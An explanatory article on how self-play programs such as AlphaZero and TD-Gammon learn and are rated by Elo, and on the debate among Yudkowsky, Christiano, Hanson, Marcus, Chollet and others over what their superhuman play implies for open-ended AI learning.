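# Do chess and Go programs keep improving through self-play past human level, and what does that show about open-ended learning in AI?

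## How self-play programs learn and how their strength is measured

In self-play, a game-playing program trains by playing against itself or an earlier version of itself. These games provide its training data, so it needs no records of human games. Researchers had tried the method on backgammon, draughts and chess for decades before it became widely known in 2017. That year, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and AlphaZero, a more general version that learns chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single algorithm.

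Both programs started from random moves, became stronger than the best human players and went on improving. They did this without being shown how people play, unlike earlier programs that had beaten top players. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion in 1997 using chess knowledge that its programmers had written into it. AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaGo Zero, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016 after first learning to predict the moves of human experts. Because the later programs learned without human examples, they are a test case for whether a system that learns from its own activity can keep improving without limit.

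### Hand-built engines

A hand-built chess engine judges a position with a formula that people wrote. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the formula used by Stockfish, the open-source engine that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. At the time, Stockfish represented each position as a list of features, including each side's material, piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Its evaluation was a weighted sum of the features, with weights that the programmers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

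A crude sum like this can be badly wrong in the middle of an exchange of pieces, because one side is about to recapture. The engine therefore plays out the pending captures and checks until the position is quiet, then applies the formula.

Most of the strength comes from looking ahead. The engine considers its own moves, the replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on to some depth, then evaluates the final positions. It works backwards from these, assuming each side picks its best move (the minimax rule). The number of move sequences grows enormously with depth, and alpha-beta search reduces it by skipping sequences that cannot change the choice of move. Suppose the engine has found that move A leaves it half a pawn ahead against the best reply. It then considers move B, and the first reply it examines leaves it a pawn behind. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth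 at most minus one pawn, and the engine can reject B without examining the other replies.

A cut of this kind never changes the result of the full calculation. How much work it saves depends on the order in which the engine examines the moves, so programmers of hand-built engines put a lot of effort into getting the engine to guess the best moves first. They also add riskier shortcuts based on chess knowledge. One assumes that passing the turn would be worse than any real move, which is usually true but fails in some endgames. The 2016 Stockfish also had a book of opening moves and a precomputed table of the best move in every endgame with six pieces or fewer. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) write in *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's account for general readers, that traditional engines use thousands of handcrafted rules and heuristics.

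### What a self-play program starts with

AlphaZero has none of these components. In the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues list the few pieces of knowledge they did build in. The program has the rules of the game, which it needs to generate legal moves and score finished games. Its input and output have the grid shape of the board. The designers also used the typical number of legal moves to set the amount of random exploration, and they capped the length of games.

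A deep neural network replaces the evaluation formula. The network is a function whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numerical parameters, written together as θ. For chess, its input is a stack of 119 grids of eight by eight squares. Some grids show where each kind of piece is now and where it was in the previous seven positions, while others record information such as castling rights and repetitions. The network has two outputs. The policy, p, gives a probability for each possible move. The value, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result of the game for the player to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

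Before training, the parameters are random and both outputs are worthless. Training consists of repeating one loop a very large number of times.

### One turn of the training loop

The program plays a game against itself, and before every move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives the fullest description of this search. The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board. For every move *a* in a position *s*, it keeps three numbers: *N*, how often it has tried the move; *Q*, the average value of the positions it reached through that move; and *P*, the probability that the network's policy gave the move.

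A single simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest sum Q + U, where

U(s, a) = k · P(s, a) · √(total visits to moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. U is large for a move that the network likes and that the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as the visits pile up. Early simulations therefore follow the network's preferences, while later ones follow the moves that have turned out well. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The search adds the position to the tree, then goes back up the path, raising each visit count by one and updating each average. AlphaZero ran 800 such simulations for every move of its training games, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess.

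The search then converts its visit counts into a new list of move probabilities, π (not the number 3.14), so a move that received half of the visits gets a probability of one half. π can differ widely from p, as an example with invented numbers shows. In a position with two legal moves, the network gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. As the search looks further ahead, the average value settles at 0.1 for the first move and 0.3 for the second. With k = 1 and 800 simulations, the selection rule assigns about 92 simulations to the first move and 708 to the second, so π is roughly (0.12, 0.88) and favors the second move, whereas p favored the first.

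The program plays both sides with the same network, drawing each move at random according to π, until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1 from the viewpoint of the player to move in each position. Each position in the game now has two training targets, π and z. Without some randomness the program might replay the same few games, so the designers mix noise into the network's probabilities at the root of each search. In AlphaGo Zero the noise had a weight of one quarter in this mix. The noise leads the search to examine moves it might otherwise skip, and the search can still reject the bad ones.

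The last step is to adjust the network. A standard procedure, gradient descent, changes θ a little at a time so as to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the value. If the network predicted 0.3 and the player won, the error is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49; if the player lost, it is 1.69. No network can predict every result exactly, so the error over many similar positions is smallest when v equals the average result. If players win 60 of 100 such games, draw 20 and lose 20, the best prediction is 0.4.

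The term −π·log p is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities, π, and the network's, p. It is the sum of the logarithms of the network's probabilities, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of π, with the sign reversed. In the two-move example, it is about 1.10 before training and would fall to its minimum of about 0.37 if the network's probabilities matched the search's (0.12, 0.88). Minimising this term therefore pulls p towards π.

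The last term, c‖θ‖², is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant c (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). It discourages extreme parameter values, which would let the network memorise its training games instead of learning patterns that hold in new ones.

The adjusted network then plays the next round of games. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the best earlier one before it could generate training data. Its successor, AlphaZero, has no such test and always uses the latest network to play the games.

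### Why the search gives a better target than the network's own guess

A program can learn by imitating itself because π takes more computation than p, though both come from the same network. The policy p is the network's output for one position, without any search. To produce π, the program applies the network to hundreds of later positions, using the rules of the game to determine exactly what each move leads to. Where a line of play reaches the end of the game, the search uses the true result instead of an estimate. In their AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues call the search a "powerful policy improvement operator". They describe the whole method as a form of policy iteration, a classic scheme that alternates between estimating how good the current way of playing is and using the estimate to play better.

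Averaging also helps, because a neural network occasionally makes large evaluation errors. Silver and colleagues argue in the 2017 AlphaZero paper that a minimax search carries the largest errors up to the root, since it picks out extreme values, whereas the averages in MCTS let errors in a large subtree cancel out. They think this is a likely reason why MCTS works well with a neural network, but they didn't prove it. π is also not guaranteed to beat p in every position. The claim is that the search usually picks much stronger moves, which is enough for the loop to work.

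None of the three terms in the loss refers to human play. The result z comes from the rules, π comes from the network and the rules, and θ is the network's own weights. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind also trained a second network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. They used almost the same loss, except that the target π gave probability 1 to the move the human had played. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one, with 54.3 per cent correct against 49.0 per cent, but it played worse. A network that imitates people is trained towards their standard of play, so human data can limit what it learns, whereas the self-play loss contains no such standard at which progress would have to stop.

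Progress can stop for other reasons. Once the search returns the same move probabilities as the network, π equals p and the policy term no longer changes the network. This happens if the network already plays perfectly, or if its mistakes lie too deep for 800 simulations to uncover. A network may also be too small to reproduce what the search finds, in which case π stays better than p but the gap stops closing. These limits depend on the game, the search or the network, not on the strength of human players.

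### Elo ratings

Almost every claim about how strong these programs are takes the form of an Elo rating, a system that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for human chess. The gap between two ratings predicts the score between two players, with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

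expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

*Some comments on the Rating system*, a note by the International Chess Federation (FIDE), gives this formula as a close approximation to FIDE's official tables. For a gap of 200 points, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 1/1.316 ≈ 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. The table compares the formula with the official values in FIDE's (2023) rating regulations, which differ slightly at large gaps.

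| Rating gap d | 10^(−d/400) | Expected score by the formula | Official FIDE table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.562 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a gap of 800 corresponds to an expected score of 0.99. (The AlphaGo Zero paper prints the formula with the exponential function in place of a power of ten, which would give only 62 per cent for a gap of 200. The 75 per cent that Silver and colleagues state for that gap agrees with the usual version.)

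An expected score does not show how often the stronger player wins. Over 100 games, a score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. This affects comparisons between games such as chess and Go. A chess program that wins ten games out of a hundred and draws the rest scores 0.55, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 Elo points. An unbeaten Go program, under rules that exclude draws, would score 1, which corresponds to no finite rating gap. Silver, Hubert and colleagues note in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the peer-reviewed AlphaZero paper of 2018, that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in top-level chess compared with shogi or Go.

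The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding a thousand points to every player in a group would change no prediction. FIDE calls its own scale arbitrary. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced it, and ratings from different pools cannot be compared. A Go program rated 5,000, for example, is not twice as good as a chess grandmaster rated 2,500. The same limit applies to separate pools that play the same game. Computer Chess Index (2026), a rating list for chess engines, enters some of its engines on the playing site Lichess to link the two scales, but warns that they are "not directly comparable".

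A program's rating can be compared with human ratings only if games between programs and people connect the two rating pools. When DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, it included AlphaGo's matches against Lee Sedol and the European champion Fan Hui. Silver and colleagues write that without these matches, "self-play bias" would have made the ratings unrealistically high. Such a bias might arise if each version of a program is especially good at beating the version before it, because the rating gaps between versions would then add up to more than the program's real advantage over other opponents.

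A rating also depends on the conditions of play. The ratings on AlphaZero's training curves come from games in which DeepMind gave each player one second per move. A different time limit or different hardware could have changed the rating gaps between the same programs.

### Human level, perfect play and plateaus

Here, "human level" means the strength of the best human players, not the average one. Perfect play is determined by the rules of the game rather than by what people have achieved, and it means never making a move that worsens the result the position allows against a flawless opponent. Because chess and Go are finite games without chance or hidden information, every position has a definite result under perfect play, even if nobody knows what it is. Most experts believe that the starting position in chess is a draw. The endgame tables in the 2016 Stockfish provide perfect play for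 positions with very few pieces, but no such table exists for the full game. The Elo formula has no maximum rating, but a player who has reached perfect play has no mistakes left to correct.

Training compute is the computation a program uses to learn, including all its self-play games, and play-time compute is what it uses to choose moves once training is over. AlphaZero's chess training lasted about nine hours and included some 44 million games. In the 2017 version, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated games while 64 newer ones adjusted the network. For its match games, that version ran on a single machine with four chips but had a minute for each move. At 80,000 positions a second, it could search up to 4.8 million positions per move, some 6,000 times the 800 simulations it used for each move in training. The trained network can also play with no search at all, as the "raw network",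 by choosing the move to which its policy gives the highest probability. A rating for "AlphaZero" is therefore incomplete without the amount of search used, and a higher rating may come from better learning or only from longer search.

A plateau is a stretch in which more training or more computation brings little or no gain in strength. A single program whose strength clearly rises past human level is enough to show that self-play programs do not plateau at that level in its game. The claim that they never plateau is far stronger. It would be false if strength levelled off a thousand rating points above the best human player, though the weaker claim would still hold. In a finite game, strength cannot keep rising for ever, because perfect play sets a limit, but that limit may lie well beyond anything a program has reached.

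A flat curve also does not show by itself that a program is near the limit of possible strength. DeepMind trained one version of AlphaGo Zero for three days, then trained another for forty days using a network with twice as many blocks of layers. If the smaller network had stopped improving, that would have been evidence only about that network.

Only the stronger claim bears on open-ended learning, which means learning that keeps producing new and learnable skills or discoveries with no fixed end point.

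## Three readings of the record

Participants in the debate over AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero accept that the programs surpassed the best human players but disagree about what this implies. On one view, human ability does not limit a system that learns from its own activity, so such systems should surpass it in other fields too. On a more cautious view, programs keep getting stronger, but progress is gradual, requires more computation, and can go only as far as the game allows. Critics of both views think the result depends on features of board games that most other tasks lack.

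### Human level as a point on the way

In his 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the program to reopen an argument with the economist Robin Hanson. "Foom" is slang for a rise in an AI system's abilities so rapid that it leaves the rest of the world behind. Hanson thought this unlikely because ability depends on knowledge that many people and firms accumulate piece by piece. As Yudkowsky recalls the debate, Hanson expected AI to grow out of specialised components from many companies, and he attributed the human lead over chimpanzees to a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate culture.

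Yudkowsky takes AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge is the scarce ingredient. Go had looked like a good case for Hanson, because players had worked out tactics and standard corner sequences over centuries, and experts taught them to children from an early age. AlphaGo Zero used none of this and still became stronger than the versions that had started from human games. Yudkowsky reasons that if Hanson were right, discarding that knowledge should have made the program weaker.

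Yudkowsky draws a similar conclusion from the design. The original AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and it played random continuations to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero had a single network and no handcrafted features, so DeepMind didn't need a market of suppliers to build it. Within about two years, Go programs also went from being no match for professionals to far beyond them. Yudkowsky had expected gains this fast mainly from AI systems that improve their own design, which AlphaGo Zero did not do. He admits that he would have lost money betting against it.

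Yudkowsky concedes that AlphaGo is not a general intelligence and that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience. But he points out that people had the same closed system and took centuries to learn to play it well. He argues that anyone who expects the wider world to slow AI down must assume it contains facts that are very hard to learn, even for a system that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days. He wants his opponents to state that assumption openly so that later evidence can count against it.

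Silver and Sutton (2025) generalize the point about human knowledge in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They write mainly about language models, which learn from human text, and argue that human data limits such systems in two ways.

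One limit is the supply of examples. Human records do not contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered yet. A fixed method of generating artificial examples would help only for a while, because a learner that keeps improving will outgrow it. The data has to improve along with the learner, as it does in self-play.

The other limit is human judgment. Developers often train language models on ratings from people who look at a proposed answer and decide whether it is good. A model trained this way cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. For example, a person who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty supplies a grounded reward, while a cookery expert who only reads the recipe does not. In Go, the reward is grounded because the rules determine who wins, however strange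 the moves looked to an expert.

Silver and Sutton support the argument with a thought experiment. A system trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which a system that only imitated them could not have done.

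Silver and Sutton see AlphaZero as an example of what a learner can do without these limits. They credit it with "potentially unlimited scalability" in network size, experience and thinking time, though in chess and Go no program can improve beyond perfect play. They also acknowledge that agents of this kind never moved from closed problems, which have one precisely defined reward, to the open-ended problems of ordinary life.

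They propose taking that step by letting agents act in the world over long periods and learn from the signals it provides, such as exam results, heart rates, energy use or carbon dioxide levels. A second learned system would combine these signals into a reward that fits the user's goal, and the user's feedback would correct it when it went wrong. People would still help decide what counts as success, but they would judge results instead of proposals. That raises the limit on what agents can learn only where people can recognise a good result, which is easier with a cake than with a policy whose effects take decades to appear.

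Silver and Sutton also point out that actions in the real world take time, which would slow such agents down. A new drug needs trials however clever its designer is. AlphaZero, by contrast, could finish a training game of a hundred moves in about four seconds. Yudkowsky's three days depended on a computer being able to simulate the game that fast, so his comparison with centuries of human play does not transfer directly to medicine or engineering.

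### Gradual progress, paid for in computation

Four years after his post, Yudkowsky discussed the game programs again in a written conversation with Cotra and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how large a jump AlphaGo had been. He judged this by plotting the strength of Go programs against time and checking how far ahead of the existing trend DeepMind's programs were.

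Christiano measured strength in "stones". Go players describe a difference in skill by the number of extra stones the weaker player starts with, but Christiano used the word only as a unit of Elo, equal to about 230 points on DeepMind's conversion. By his account, Go programs had gained roughly one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to extra computation during play. The remaining gain of three or four stones in four years is close to the earlier trend.

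Christiano estimated that DeepMind's best later system was about eight stones stronger than AlphaGo, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of trend. (He calls this system AlphaZero, but the figures he cites come from the AlphaGo Zero paper.) He attributed about three of those stones to computation and at first estimated the lead at about five years.

Yudkowsky objected to the unit of measurement. He suspected that someone had searched through the past for one that made AlphaGo look predictable, and he asked for Elo instead. Christiano answered that the graph of past progress dated from before AlphaGo, then redid the calculation in Elo. Earlier programs had improved by about 200 points a year. DeepMind rated its best system about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at the old rate. That took five years, so the system was 11 years ahead. Christiano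 subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play, and something more because self-play ratings exaggerate differences at the top. His final estimate was a lead of about ten years, twice his earlier figure.

The revision matters to both sides. Christiano accepts that a ten-year lead is a large departure from a smooth trend. He also attributes less than half of the lead in stones to computation, so even by his figures, better methods and engineering account for most of it.

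Christiano also thinks Go had so much room for progress because so few people had worked on it. DeepMind put far more engineering into its prototype than any earlier team had put into a Go program. He expects sudden gains to be common in fields that have had little attention, and rare once a field becomes an industry in which many firms compete and spend heavily. Yudkowsky agreed that they really differed here, because he was thinking of AI as an innovation and Christiano was thinking of it as an industry. He added that people who like smooth graphs can always find some industry that has one.

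Chess should help separate the two explanations, because programmers had worked on chess engines for decades. If neglect explains the leap in Go, neural networks should have made less difference in chess. When Christiano asked Yudkowsky what a graph of engine strength would look like, Yudkowsky guessed that it would show a jump for Deep Blue, a levelling off, and another jump for DeepMind's programs, but he said he held no strong opinion. He also pointed out that DeepMind had been aiming for a simpler and more general program, not the strongest possible chess engine. Christiano produced a rating list but thought it ended too soon to show the full effect of neural networks, so neither settled the point.

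Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, asked how long programs took to cross the range of human ability. If the gap between a beginner and a champion is small on any absolute scale, a program that reaches the bottom of the range should soon reach the top. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing at about 49 years, and Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts it at more than 30. The best chess engines kept improving for at least 14 years after passing the human record.

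These figures are compatible with Yudkowsky's three days because they measure different things. Grace counts the calendar years in which people wrote successive programs and ran them on steadily faster machines. The three days are the length of one training run, which DeepMind could start only because earlier researchers had developed the methods it relied on, including Monte Carlo tree search. Progress can therefore be slow across a field even when it is very fast within a single run. The length of a run also doesn't show how much hardware it needed. Yudkowsky mentions that AlphaGo Zero used only four of Google's specialised chips, but that is the number it used to play. Generating AlphaZero's training games took thousands of such chips.

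Christiano and Grace agree with Yudkowsky that programs did not level off at human level. Grace goes further, writing that "we know of no particular upper bound to chess performance." Perfect play is an upper bound, but neither she nor Christiano claims to know how strong it would be.

Christiano also conceded that progress would be extremely fast if AI systems improved AI research the way AlphaZero improved at its games, but he doubts that research is like that. He expects the first systems that can improve themselves without help to do so slowly, and later ones to do so faster, so people could see the change coming in the measurements. Yudkowsky expects a threshold beyond which self-improvement quickly becomes fast.

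### A result about closed games

Hanson had answered Yudkowsky's post soon after it appeared. He praised AlphaGo Zero but saw it as another of the simple, general tools that have long outperformed people at particular tasks in computer science. A sorting routine, for example, orders a list better than any person, and linear regression often predicts better than people do. Even taken together, the tools found so far have fallen far short of general intelligence. Hanson expected more of them and saw no reason to think that AlphaGo Zero was the last or nearly the last.

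He also explained why he gives little weight to simple designs. For most practical problems, engineers combine many simple tools in complicated ways, and managing the complications is the hardest part of the work. In a large system like this, the details matter more than the overall architecture. He would want evidence from systems that are good at many things, and the human brain is the main example so far. He can infer little about how complicated such a system must be from a simple program that is excellent at Go.

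The comparison with sorting understates what was new about AlphaGo Zero, which replaced knowledge that people had built up with great effort over centuries. Sorting a list never required such knowledge. AlphaGo Zero did this in only one field, however, while Hanson's claim was about a range of tasks as wide as the economy. Yudkowsky's evidence weakens the idea that accumulated human knowledge is hard to replace in any one field, but it doesn't show how many different learners the other fields would need.

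Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputes the claim that the programs started from nothing. DeepMind had written that AlphaGo Zero learned "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, makes the issue more precise by describing cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing the world, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. For a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be minimal, perhaps just a rule for adjusting the network after a reward.

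By this standard, AlphaGo Zero was well equipped. Besides the rules and the shape of the board, its programmers supplied the tree search procedure. They gave the network convolutional layers, which let it recognise the same pattern of stones anywhere on the board. They also used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected, but did not do so for chess, where this symmetry does not hold. Marcus sees human knowledge in such choices.

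Marcus contrasts AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari games from the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, without the rules or any tree search. That system was closer to a blank slate, and he assumes it could not have reached a high standard at Go. He infers that AlphaGo Zero owes part of its strength to its extra structure. This is plausible, but he cites no experiment that tested the Atari system on Go.

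Marcus accepted that the method may well produce superhuman play in other two-player games where both players see the whole position, one player's gain is the other's loss, chance plays no part, and the moves come from a definite list. Poker players can't see the whole position, and DeepStack, a successful poker program of the time, needed different built-in machinery. The board game Diplomacy requires players to form alliances, and so to understand what other people want. Marcus expected the method to become less effective the further a task lay from these games.

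He also pointed to the lack of transfer. A person who knows Go can play on a smaller board, try to lose on purpose, or apply some habits of thought to another game. There was no evidence that DeepMind's programs could use what they had learned in one game to play another, and Marcus thought that even a new board size might require training from scratch.

Part of Marcus's criticism is out of date. He complained that DeepMind had not reported results for the AlphaGo family on Atari games. But Silver and Sutton cite a 2019 DeepMind program that mastered Atari games, Go, chess and shogi, and that planned with a model it had learned. The program extends the approach to more kinds of games and reduces what programmers must build in, but it does not show that knowledge transfers from one game to another.

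Even where Marcus is right, his argument gives no reason to expect a program to stop at human level. Tree search and convolution help a program learn, but neither contains a human standard of play. They matter when a program is applied to a new field. If every field needs its own built-in structure, people will have to supply it each time, and the program will not move from field to field by itself.

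François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, first raised the subject in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that all intelligence is specialised, with Go programs as an extreme case. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance when its results are averaged over every possible problem.

Yudkowsky replied to him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked. The real world, he argues, is not a random draw from all possible problems. It has regularities, and some learners can pick up more of them than others. His example is predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal for a single kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession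 learns from the tosses: after M heads and N tails, it gives the next head a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the next toss a 151/227 chance of heads, or about 0.67. The rule soon does almost as well as the fixed predictor on the coin that predictor suits best, and it can handle any other bias too. If heads and tails strictly alternate, though, a person will see the pattern, while Laplace's rule will keep predicting about one half. So some learners are more general than others, and a more general learner need not do much worse on particular problems.

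Yudkowsky's next example is Go. People keep their knowledge of the game in records and in other players' minds, and future masters grow up playing stronger players. AlphaGo Zero surpassed all that knowledge as a self-contained system. He asks why general problem-solving should be impossible to learn in the same way. "Human civilization taught itself by a certain sort of self-play," he writes, since no aliens were there to teach it.

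The analogy is incomplete because human beings also got feedback from the world when they were wrong, which Silver and Sutton would supply with grounded rewards. The coin example shows that some learners are more general than others, but not that practice makes a learner more general. Laplace's rule, for instance, will never detect alternation, however many coin flips it is given.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, bases his argument on the distinction between skill and intelligence. He argues that skill can come from built-in knowledge or from practice, and that with enough of either, developers can make a system as skilled as they like. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. In his view, people tend to treat chess as a sign of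 intelligence because a person has to learn it with general abilities that are useful elsewhere, but a machine can play it without those abilities. He says researchers learned from Deep Blue how to build a chess program, but very little about human thought.

Chollet uses a lookup table to illustrate skill gained from large amounts of data. The program stores a good action for each of a huge number of situations and, in a new situation, uses the action stored for the most similar one. Its ability to generalise depends on its fixed measure of similarity, so more data does not improve it. Yet with enough stored situations, it could "solve" any task for which developers can generate unlimited examples, including any video game. Chollet considers the neural networks of the time to be similar in kind. He cites OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in a restricted version of the video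 game Dota 2 and beat top professionals. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

Describing AlphaZero as a lookup table goes too far. Its 44 million training games covered a tiny share of possible chess positions, so its network must have learned patterns that also hold in positions outside those games. Chollet's point about efficiency is harder to dismiss. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, and AlphaZero played some 240 times as many. A human master learns far more from each game, although the program looks like the faster learner when Yudkowsky compares three days with centuries.

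Chollet also wrote that, as far as he knew, AlphaZero had found no use outside board games. Since then DeepMind has used trial-and-error learning in its mathematics system, AlphaProof. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and then generated a hundred million. But formal proof is like Go in that a computer can check every result exactly.

### The questions that divide them

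Neither Chollet's argument nor Yudkowsky's gives a reason to expect a plateau at human level. If, as Chollet argues, unlimited practice can produce any level of skill, a program that generates its own practice should pass the best human players and keep improving. Another superhuman game program would therefore not settle the dispute, though other facts about the gains might.

One question is what produced the programs' gains. Christiano attributes a substantial share of the gains to computation, while Yudkowsky stresses the simpler design. Distinguishing between these explanations requires separating the strength a network has learned from the strength search adds during play, and then measuring how much extra training each further gain requires.

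Another question is where the gains stop, and whether the program or the game is the cause. A plateau near perfect play would show that self-play had worked very well, but it would also be a reason not to treat a board game as a model of open-ended learning.

It also matters whether the gains hold against other kinds of opponents. Christiano suspected that self-play ratings exaggerate differences at the top, and OpenAI Five lost to players well below the professionals it had beaten. If a Go or chess program has similar weaknesses, part of its rating reflects only skill against opponents like itself.

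The widest disagreement is about what transfers to other tasks. A board game gives the learner a fast, exact simulator, an indisputable result, and an opponent that improves at the same rate. Silver and Sutton think measurements from the world can replace the indisputable result, though they accept that the world will be slower than a simulator. Marcus expects each new kind of task to need its own built-in structure, and Hanson expects broad ability to require many tools.

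## What happened when programs passed the best human players

The first chess programs to overtake the best human players did not learn by self-play. People wrote and tuned them, and kept making them stronger for years afterwards. They are a useful comparison for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero because they show that programs can improve past human level without self-play.

### Chess engines after Deep Blue

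AI Impacts dates the point when computers overtook humans at chess to 2006. It does not use Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which people often use as the date, because winning one match does not show that a program has the higher rating. In 2006 the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list. The highest rating any person had reached by then was Kasparov's 2851. A lead of 51 points would give Rybka an expected score of about 57 per cent, but the two ratings come from different pools, so programs may have overtaken humans a few years before or after 2006.

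The start of the 49-year crossing is just as approximate. It comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a program at about 800, a beginner's rating, in 1957. AI Impacts could not find Moravec's sources. The program was probably Alex Bernstein's, which one reference work calls the first complete chess program. If so, computers reached the level of human beginners almost as soon as they could play.

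On these figures, engines gained about 2,100 points in the 49 years to 2006, or 43 a year. By July 2020 the best engine on the Swedish list was rated 3558, which is 656 points above Rybka, a gain of 47 a year. The pace did not drop at human level, though the comparison is crude because Moravec's figure comes from outside the Swedish pool and the last few years follow the publication of AlphaZero. But Silver and colleagues also write in the 2018 AlphaZero paper that chess programs using evaluation formulas written by people progressed steadily for two decades after Deep Blue.

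An engine that scores positions with a formula written by people can still outplay them, because most of its strength comes from search, which faster computers and better shortcuts deepened over the years. So self-play is not the only way to pass human level. The case for it must rest on how little people need to supply and how quickly the program reaches that point.

### Go, and who crossed first

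In Go, hand-built programs took much longer to become strong. Grace starts the record with a program Albert Zobrist wrote for his thesis in 1968. By 1987 programs were probably better than human beginners. But David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading programs, warns that the early data are poor because programs rarely entered tournaments.

Grace dates the end of the crossing to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are too few to establish a rating, so she adds an argument from a later result. AlphaGo Zero beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version would have won more than 11 per cent of a long series against Ke Jie, then under the Elo model AlphaGo Zero would win more than half. That condition is easy to meet for a program that had just beaten him and had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals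 in January.

That earlier program, AlphaGo Master, had already passed the best Go players, but it had started its training from human games. AlphaGo Zero matters because it passed them without human examples, and because DeepMind recorded its strength from random play onward.

### TD-Gammon, an early self-play learner

A self-play program had come close to the best human backgammon players a quarter of a century earlier. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built the program, TD-Gammon, in the early 1990s. Backgammon players roll dice before each move. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so every turn has several hundred continuations and deep search is impractical. TD-Gammon instead used a small neural network to estimate the expected result of a position, and it chose the move that led to the best estimate.

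The training method, as Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes it, uses the difference between successive estimates. The network plays both sides, starting from random weights. If Y(t) is its estimate at move t, the weights w change after each move by

w(t+1) − w(t) = α · (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Here α is a small constant that sets the size of the change, and ∇Y(k) is the direction in which changing the weights raises the estimate for position k. If the position at move t+1 looks better than the one before it, the rule raises the earlier estimates. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1). Over many games, information about who won spreads backwards from the final positions to the opening. In AlphaZero, by contrast, a tree search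 supplies the target for the network's move probabilities.

A network with 40 internal units and only the raw board as input reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. It was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-made inputs for ideas such as the strength of a blockade. Tesauro then gave the self-play network the same hand-made inputs, and it far surpassed Neurogammon and every other backgammon program. The table shows its results against top players. A ply is one side's move. The training figures come from the wiki entry *TD Gammon*.

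| Version | Training games | Lookahead | Human opposition | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 0.3 million | 1 ply | Three leading players | −13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 (1992) | 0.8 million | 2 ply | Top players at the World Cup | −7 points in 38 games |
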